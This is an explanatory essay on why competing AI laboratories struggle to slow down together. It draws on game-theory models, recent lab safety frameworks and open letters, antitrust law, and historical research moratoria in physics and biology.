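| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Cut corners | 5 | 2 |

The two laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both cut corners and each get a payoff of 2, although they would each have got 4 if both had kept their promises.

Suppose customers would abandon a careless laboratory if a careful one were available, which lowers the value of cutting corners against a careful rival from 5 to 3. Each laboratory now prefers to be careful as long as the other is too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they doubt each other. If a laboratory thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so being careful is better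 if p is above two-thirds.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot from shared restraint, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer badly if everyone cuts corners. In the example, raising the value of being careful alone from 0 to 1 lowers the trust required from two-thirds to a half. A fine of 3 for cutting corners, applied to the original table, would make trust unnecessary, because being careful would be better whatever the other company did.

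These conditions also help explain why some industries regulate themselves better than others. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the American nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can punish companies. So voluntary promises may work better if someone outside the industry can enforce them.

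Companies can cooperate on safety, for example by agreeing on how thoroughly to test a model, and still compete to make the best one. But they have to be able to tell whether others are keeping the agreement, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical model assumes this is easier than it is. A company may cut corners without realising it, or honestly disagree with the others about what it promised.

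### The most optimistic laboratory decides

In the racing model, teams with no enmity always choose complete safety. But people who all want the best for humanity can still take too many risks if they judge those risks differently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines decisions that any one member of a group can make for everybody. Each member estimates whether an action would do good, and some will be too optimistic. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

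Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good. In a group of N people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, or about 58% for five people and 82% for ten. This is true even if nobody in the group is selfish or optimistic by temperament.

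In one real case, many landowners could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, did so. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group or require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the best minimum for that estimate is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. By this reasoning, a laboratory that is the only one willing to train a certain kind of system should suspect that it has underestimated the danger.

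The curse is probably weaker in AI than these figures suggest, because laboratories read the same research and make some of the same mistakes. When they all make the same mistake, deferring to the majority does not correct it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends acting alone. The argument has some merit, because a lone dissenter can also publish a warning that everyone else would rather suppress. Bostrom and colleagues themselves note that having many possible actors helps when an action is good, because someone will probably take it even if others are too timid.

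One laboratory can block an agreement that requires every laboratory to slow down, just as one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. If ten laboratories each had a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten joined. An agreement has a better chance of taking effect if it can start without the most reluctant laboratory.

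### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Two leading laboratories address the problem of careless rivals in their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to change its required safeguards if a competitor releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

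Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. There is a reasonable case for it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, strict limits on a similar model may inconvenience honest users and protect few people. But the requirement to stay more protective than a careless competitor sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 out of 100 and the competitor's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the requirement.

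The condition on overall risk is the main limit on relaxing safeguards, but it may miss small increases that add up. Suppose a careless release creates a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and four other companies could each add 0.3 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each might call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to 3.2%. The promise to announce any change helps because outsiders could add up the contributions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

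Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced this commitment with plans that do not depend on what competitors do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

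An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will at least match their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own models until it does.
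- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promise about a lead follows the racing model, in which a team far ahead can be careful and still win. The promise to match careful competitors is one that a player in a stag hunt would make. But neither promise covers the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or too secretive to judge. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

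Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. This harms more than Anthropic's reputation, because the value of conditional promises depends on trust. Defending the change, an executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quotes, that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A promise that the company would abandon under pressure may give false comfort, but once it is removed, competitors can see that they cannot count on Anthropic's restraint either.

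In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it did pause some training that summer. The new policy leaves more of the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

### Calls to slow down together

Laboratories that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter included no means of checking that laboratories had stopped. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory announced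 a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

In October 2025 the institute coordinated a shorter statement that went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public clearly supports it. More than 700 people had signed when it was announced, including five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The demand resembles the strong precautionary principle, since it puts the burden of proof on developers, but it also requires public consent, even for a safe superintelligence. The statement did not specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

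*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026 and signed by people inside the AI industry, called for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not call for an immediate slowdown, so a researcher who wanted rapid progress that year could sign it without contradiction.

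*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, 267 of whom withheld their names. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with staff from Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines.

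OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. It said in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI if frontier development accelerated enough. Sam Altman had also become more open to the idea after the Hugging Face break-in. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

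Signing takes little effort and commits nobody to stopping. But Askell and colleagues argue that competitors often start to cooperate only once they know they share a concern, and a public list of signatories provides that knowledge. Mowshowitz also argues persuasively for building the tools for a slowdown early, because governments and companies that wait until they urgently need to slow down may fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Even a person who considers a slowdown unlikely might want the option in case it is needed.

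### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Over the following months OpenAI moved from supporting the tools to proposing limits. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that laboratories needed shared standards for when to slow or stop development. He wanted Congress to make safety requirements compulsory, but suggested that laboratories start building voluntary standards without waiting for it. On 21 September the company called for common measurements and incident reports in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on development in November.

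The fullest version came on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want frontier laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They would limit even a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

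According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, while common rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do. In stag hunt terms, such rules would increase trust. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has left open where the first limit would lie and what a developer would have to do to pass. Laboratories can therefore easily support a limit while each imagines a different one.

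OpenAI proposes perplexity as one measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The company has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time.

Perplexity is a useful measure because a laboratory can calculate it during training, long before release, and it usually improves smoothly. However, laboratories would need to use the same secret test text and account for differences in how their models divide text into pieces. More seriously, reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking or research without changing its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to detect such improvements.

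In the racing model, publishing the scores can also increase danger, because teams that know they are close take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires. Publishing seems worthwhile if the scores lead to enforceable limits, but otherwise it would only give laboratories a more precise idea of how far behind they are.

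### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law complicates any plan for companies to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

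Antitrust law exists because agreements between competitors usually harm customers. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price of bread rises. Four laboratories that agree to delay better models may likewise deprive customers of something they would have bought. In the United States, subscribers suing the laboratories would have to show that there was an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Several chief executives might independently favour slower progress because they have seen similar test results.

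An actual agreement to halt progress would be legally riskier for the companies. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that a general claim that competition is dangerous is no defence. Laboratories that agreed to halt progress because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar claim. A common testing standard that leaves each company free to compete is easier to defend, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

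Companies face the least legal risk when they act through government. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask for legislation, even if it would restrict competition, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it is not conspiring with anyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, which appealed to the government, therefore carries less legal risk than a private pact. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes both collective action by laboratories and government measures to change incentives and support monitoring. The laboratories' voluntary action could start sooner, but it carries more legal risk.

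### China and the power of large firms

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would not slow down. Amodei, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, had warned that same month about authoritarian governments building models "more powerful than those built by the US", as Willison records. These positions are compatible if he wants a slowdown that includes China, or one that uses up only part of an American lead.

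In the racing model, this objection rests on claims about enmity and the size of the lead. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe has an enmity of 1, and accepts a 70% chance of disaster to protect a lead of 0.3. Someone who would only regret a Chinese victory can be more cautious. With a large lead, either could act safely. The performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suggests that the lead is small, which strengthens the case against a long pause by American companies alone.

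The objection is weaker if Chinese developers depend on American progress. Amodei wanted action against "distillation", the practice of training one model on another's answers. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, slower American progress also slows them down. China's government would have its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, so its participation is worth testing in negotiations before anyone rules it out.

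Another objection is that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. A limit on capability would stop a newcomer from overtaking them with a better model, and safety requirements are proportionately harder for a small company to meet. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, which a company with few spare computers would struggle to provide. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few rich laboratories at the frontier and should not entrench them. Exempting everyone else would spare small companies this burden, but a newcomer would face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

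A limit could also weaken the leading laboratories, because they would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up. The effect depends on who sets the limits and who judges whether a laboratory has passed the tests. If the largest laboratories did both, they could write tests that suited their own methods.

Reducing competition for the sake of safety conflicts with distributing power. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less pressure to take risks. People who fear concentrated power want teams to stay separate. A single laboratory with no rivals could be careful without falling behind, but nobody could replace it if it chose not to be careful.

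### Should a laboratory pause alone?

If a cautious laboratory pauses without an agreement with its rivals, how far the pause slows the field depends mainly on the laboratory's lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, and its rivals do not rely on its research, the frontier stands still for three months, until the second laboratory catches up, and then advances at that laboratory's pace. During the other nine months, the cautious laboratory falls well behind without slowing the field. A pause by a laboratory in third place would not slow the frontier at all.

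One laboratory's pause may make the field safer even if it doesn't slow it, because the pause also changes how rivals behave. Armstrong and colleagues consider only teams that all race, but their rules can also be applied to a leader that chooses complete safety and accepts defeat. With two teams, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% when both race. If the leader stops racing, its rival no longer has to hurry and can win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance falls to about 30%. The leader would hate this outcome, but everyone else would be safer.

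A third team can reverse the result. If it is only 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other, and the second team can stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%. Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections is therefore right if a pause leaves less careful companies in a close race, but not if one of them is well ahead. A close race seems more likely, because several American laboratories and at least one Chinese developer are near the frontier.

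The argument changes again if developing a model is itself dangerous, whether or not the laboratory wins, as the break-ins during tests showed. If five laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%. If one laboratory stops, that chance falls to 7.8%, even if the others carry on as before. Carla's excuse does not apply to these accidents, because a rival's carelessness does not make an accident at her own laboratory any less likely.

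A pause may also persuade others. Askell and colleagues describe trust as self-reinforcing, since a company's promises become more believable when it visibly gives something up. A laboratory that pauses and publishes its reasons gives regulators evidence they could not otherwise get. But it may lose the staff, income and computing power it needs for safety research, and competitors may treat its absence as an opportunity.

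A short pause to fix a known danger is worth making even if no rival joins. An indefinite halt is much harder to justify unless the laboratory has a long lead or good reason to think the next company will be careful. A laboratory could instead publish a conditional offer stating how long it would stop, which competitors would have to join, and what evidence it would accept that they had stopped. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a partial version of this, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. An offer that took effect once the two or three closest rivals agreed would be easier to trigger, and would show whether competition with one another was keeping those rivals from slowing down.

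## When scientists agreed to stop

A laboratory thinking about a joint pause has little to go on within AI, but physicists and biologists have tried to halt dangerous work several times. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a line of research. The people who could do the work stop for a set period, or until someone has settled a particular question, and then decide whether to resume. People often use the word for other restraints that work differently:

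- A **ban** is a rule made by an authority, usually with penalties and no planned end.
- A **funding cut** stops one funder's money. Anyone with another source of money can carry on.
- A **delay for testing** keeps one product from its users until it passes certain tests, while research continues. OpenAI's delay of Astra was an example.

Scientists can also agree to keep their results secret while they go on working, as physicists tried to do in 1939.

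### Fission secrets

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned in January 1939 that chemists in Germany had split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard, then in New York, wanted to keep such results from Germany.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to send a telegram if his own colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No telegram came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that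 fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi thought science depended on publication, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to support the plan, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

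Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, attributes this to a single published letter, but Weart found several reasons. The French team disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that it would stop Germany from finding out. They could hardly believe that everyone would respect an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news release also suggested that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery.

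The plan collapsed after about a month. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

American physicists succeeded in withholding nuclear research from publication in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. A government committee left any censorship to them. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, and Columbia asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

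In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without realising that it mattered for bombs. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee held back the sensitive ones and promised the authors credit later. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

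Breit had the journals' cooperation from the start, and he wrote to them as Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan. But the physicists restricted only publication and continued the research, which led to the atomic bomb.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying a gene that caused cancer or antibiotic resistance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg proposed a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments in 1974. These experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting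 DNA from animal viruses into them.

The committee published its request in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. A few experiments remained off limits.

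In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines. It began to relax them within a few years, as experience and tests suggested that the work was much less dangerous than people had feared. Updated versions of the guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

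Asilomar is the usual example of scientists restraining themselves successfully. They stopped their research before anyone was hurt, and they found a way to continue it. But the research never turned out to be too dangerous to resume, so nobody knows whether they would have given it up for good if it had.

Critics also objected to who made the decision. Lawyers and journalists attended, but almost everyone with a say was a scientist. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed it. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the city did not ban it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. They defend this by saying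 that a narrow agenda let them agree within days, which they could hardly have done on the future of human genetics.

Entrepreneurs were interested from the beginning. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), an experiment that heightened safety fears also encouraged them. But Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976, after the moratorium ended. Compliance got worse once there was a commercial race. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

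### Viruses that spread more easily

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that terrorists would copy the method.

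Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments on modified H5N1 viruses on 20 January 2012. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments review their rules. The pause lasted a year, and nobody appears to have broken it. The researchers then declared that the aims of the pause had been met in some countries, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Kawaoka had to wait because the United States had not finished its rules, but Fouchier planned to restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund.

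Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. As at Asilomar, the people who wanted to do the research decided when to resume it.

The US government imposed the next halt. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how two groups of scientists then formed, each with hundreds of supporters. One wanted a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits before gain-of-function work continued. The other replied that existing precautions were adequate and that nobody can predict which research will prove useful.

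In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. People call this "gain-of-function" research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017) reports that the pause stopped 21 studies, ten of which later received exemptions. The pause did not apply to privately funded research. NIH ended it in December 2017, when a new review process for the riskiest proposals was ready.

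Only four projects were reviewed under that process in seven years, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them had misunderstood the definition, or most of the research was not being reviewed.

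The Covid-19 pandemic made the definition of gain-of-function research a political issue. The virus's origin is still unknown, but NIH had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. At a hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. As Epstein points out, Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant research that required the special review.

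In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that this stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment. Scientists who fail to report such research can lose access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Unlike a moratorium, the policy has no end date, and it restricts only federal funding. It gives agencies 180 days to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they do.

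Even some people who want tighter rules doubt that this one is clear enough. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned against the riskiest experiments, said agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

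### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. This was more a widely shared norm than a formal moratorium. The organisers left researchers free to edit embryos in the laboratory and set no date for reconsidering their position.

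In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent the girls from catching the virus from their father. Several American scientists knew about his plans but did not warn the public. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

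He Jiankui argued that his work met published ethical standards. American experts had reported in 2017 that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight. Few scientists thought his experiment came close to qualifying, but when a rule has exceptions, an overconfident person can claim that one applies.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. They suggested about five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Others preferred permanent regulation, partly because a moratorium would not bind someone willing to work in secret. No global agreement followed, though most countries with laws on the subject prohibit the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has prevented regulators from considering applications.

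Nobody has formally ended this restraint, but pressure on it is growing. In June 2026, after scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, some of their colleagues feared that the work would encourage others to go further (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

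### Stopping before it is possible

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not stop mirror bacteria from spreading through people, animals and plants.

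In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned of this danger in *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, or fund such attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. This is close to the strong precautionary principle.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Stopping now would therefore disrupt little, since no company sells mirror life and few careers depend on it. The US policy of July 2026 prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But Huxiu notes that no government had passed a law against the research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet.

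The difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Researchers can make many of them without a living mirror cell, but some of the tools for making them would also help to build one. A ban on the finished organism has wide support but might come too late if every component already existed. Banning the components would block useful research to prevent something that may never happen.

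### What helped halts to hold

Five conditions seem to have helped. The table gives a rough judgement of each case. It leaves out mirror bacteria because nobody can make them yet.

| Halt | Few actors | Shared funder or gatekeeper | Clear line | Short term | Modest commercial stakes | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Yes | No | Fairly | No end date | Mostly | No |
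| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Yes | Yes, the journals | Fairly | No end date | Yes | Yes, in the United States |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Fairly | Mostly | Yes | 7 months | Yes, at first | Yes |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Yes | 1 year | Yes | Yes |
| US virus funding pause, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 3 years | Yes | Yes, with exemptions |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | Disputed | No end date | Growing | No |

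An agreement to halt research is more likely to be broken when more laboratories could break it and when it lasts longer. Suppose that a dozen laboratories can do an experiment and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking the agreement. The chance that at least one does so is 11% in the first year and 70% over ten years. With 300 laboratories, the chance is 95% in the first year.

**Few actors.** AI meets this condition fairly well, since few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Undark quotes an estimate of perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide for the riskiest virus research. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic. But even a small group can fail to agree if one member refuses. In early 1939 only the Columbia and Paris groups were doing the crucial experiment, and the plan failed because Joliot expected others to publish anyway. The leading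 AI developers include companies in both the United States and China, which have at least as much reason to distrust each other as those two groups had.

NIH could make American virologists stop because it paid for much of their work. Frontier AI laboratories have no such shared funder. They raise money from many private investors, who mostly want them to move faster. The nearest equivalent to NIH's funding may be the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies design and manufacture. Governments could use that supply to enforce a halt, much as Breit used the journals, but this would be closer to a ban than to an agreement among researchers.

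Berg's committee drew a clear line by naming particular experiments, so biologists could tell before starting whether an experiment was on the list. AI developers can state in advance how much computing power a training run will use, but that figure is an imperfect guide to what the model will be able to do, especially after reinforcement learning. A line based on dangerous capabilities would address the concern more directly, but developers often discover those capabilities only after training. The confusion over gain-of-function research shows that a vague line can stop harmless work and still let dangerous work through.

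A halt is easier to keep short when it has a task that people can finish. The biologists at Asilomar had to agree on precautions, and OpenAI used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards. A halt until researchers can align superintelligence could last indefinitely, because nobody knows how long that would take or whether it is possible. Even a short halt sets research back further in AI than it did in biology, because a laboratory may miss several generations of models in six months.

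**Modest commercial stakes.** AI fails this test most clearly. No company depended on recombinant DNA in 1974, while frontier laboratories depend on selling ever better models. A researcher who joined Berg's moratorium risked losing a few months and perhaps a discovery. Szilard thought even a sacrifice of that size was too much to ask of young physicists, and suggested paying them extra for not publishing. A comparable payment to a frontier laboratory would be many billions of dollars.

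A general halt to frontier AI therefore meets one condition fairly well and the others poorly. Halting particular kinds of work looks more promising. When the US administration asked laboratories to pause research on breaking cryptography, only a few could do that work, and their customers were not paying for it. Yet it is unclear whether all of them stopped.

### Why four cases do not make a rule

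These cases are famous because they were dramatic. Researchers may have abandoned many other dangerous projects after a quiet conversation, and other attempts to organise a halt may have failed too early for anyone to remember. A fair test would need a list of proposed halts that someone drew up without knowing how they turned out.

There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only six rows, several of which involve the same people. The conditions also tend to occur together. Recombinant DNA had a clear line, a short halt and little commercial pressure, so it is impossible to tell from that case which of these mattered, or whether it succeeded mostly because of Berg's reputation. In the fission cases, the same physicists who had resisted secrecy in 1939 accepted it once France was falling, which suggests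 that fear of an enemy can matter more than any of the five conditions.

"Holding" also means different things in different rows. The censors of 1940 stopped publication but not research, and the 2014 pause stopped federal funding but not private work. A halt can also hold without making anyone safer if the people who observe it were never going to do the most dangerous experiments. Nobody in these cases tried to stop an industry nearly as large as AI. The cases give reason to expect that doing so would be difficult, but they cannot show that an attempt would fail.

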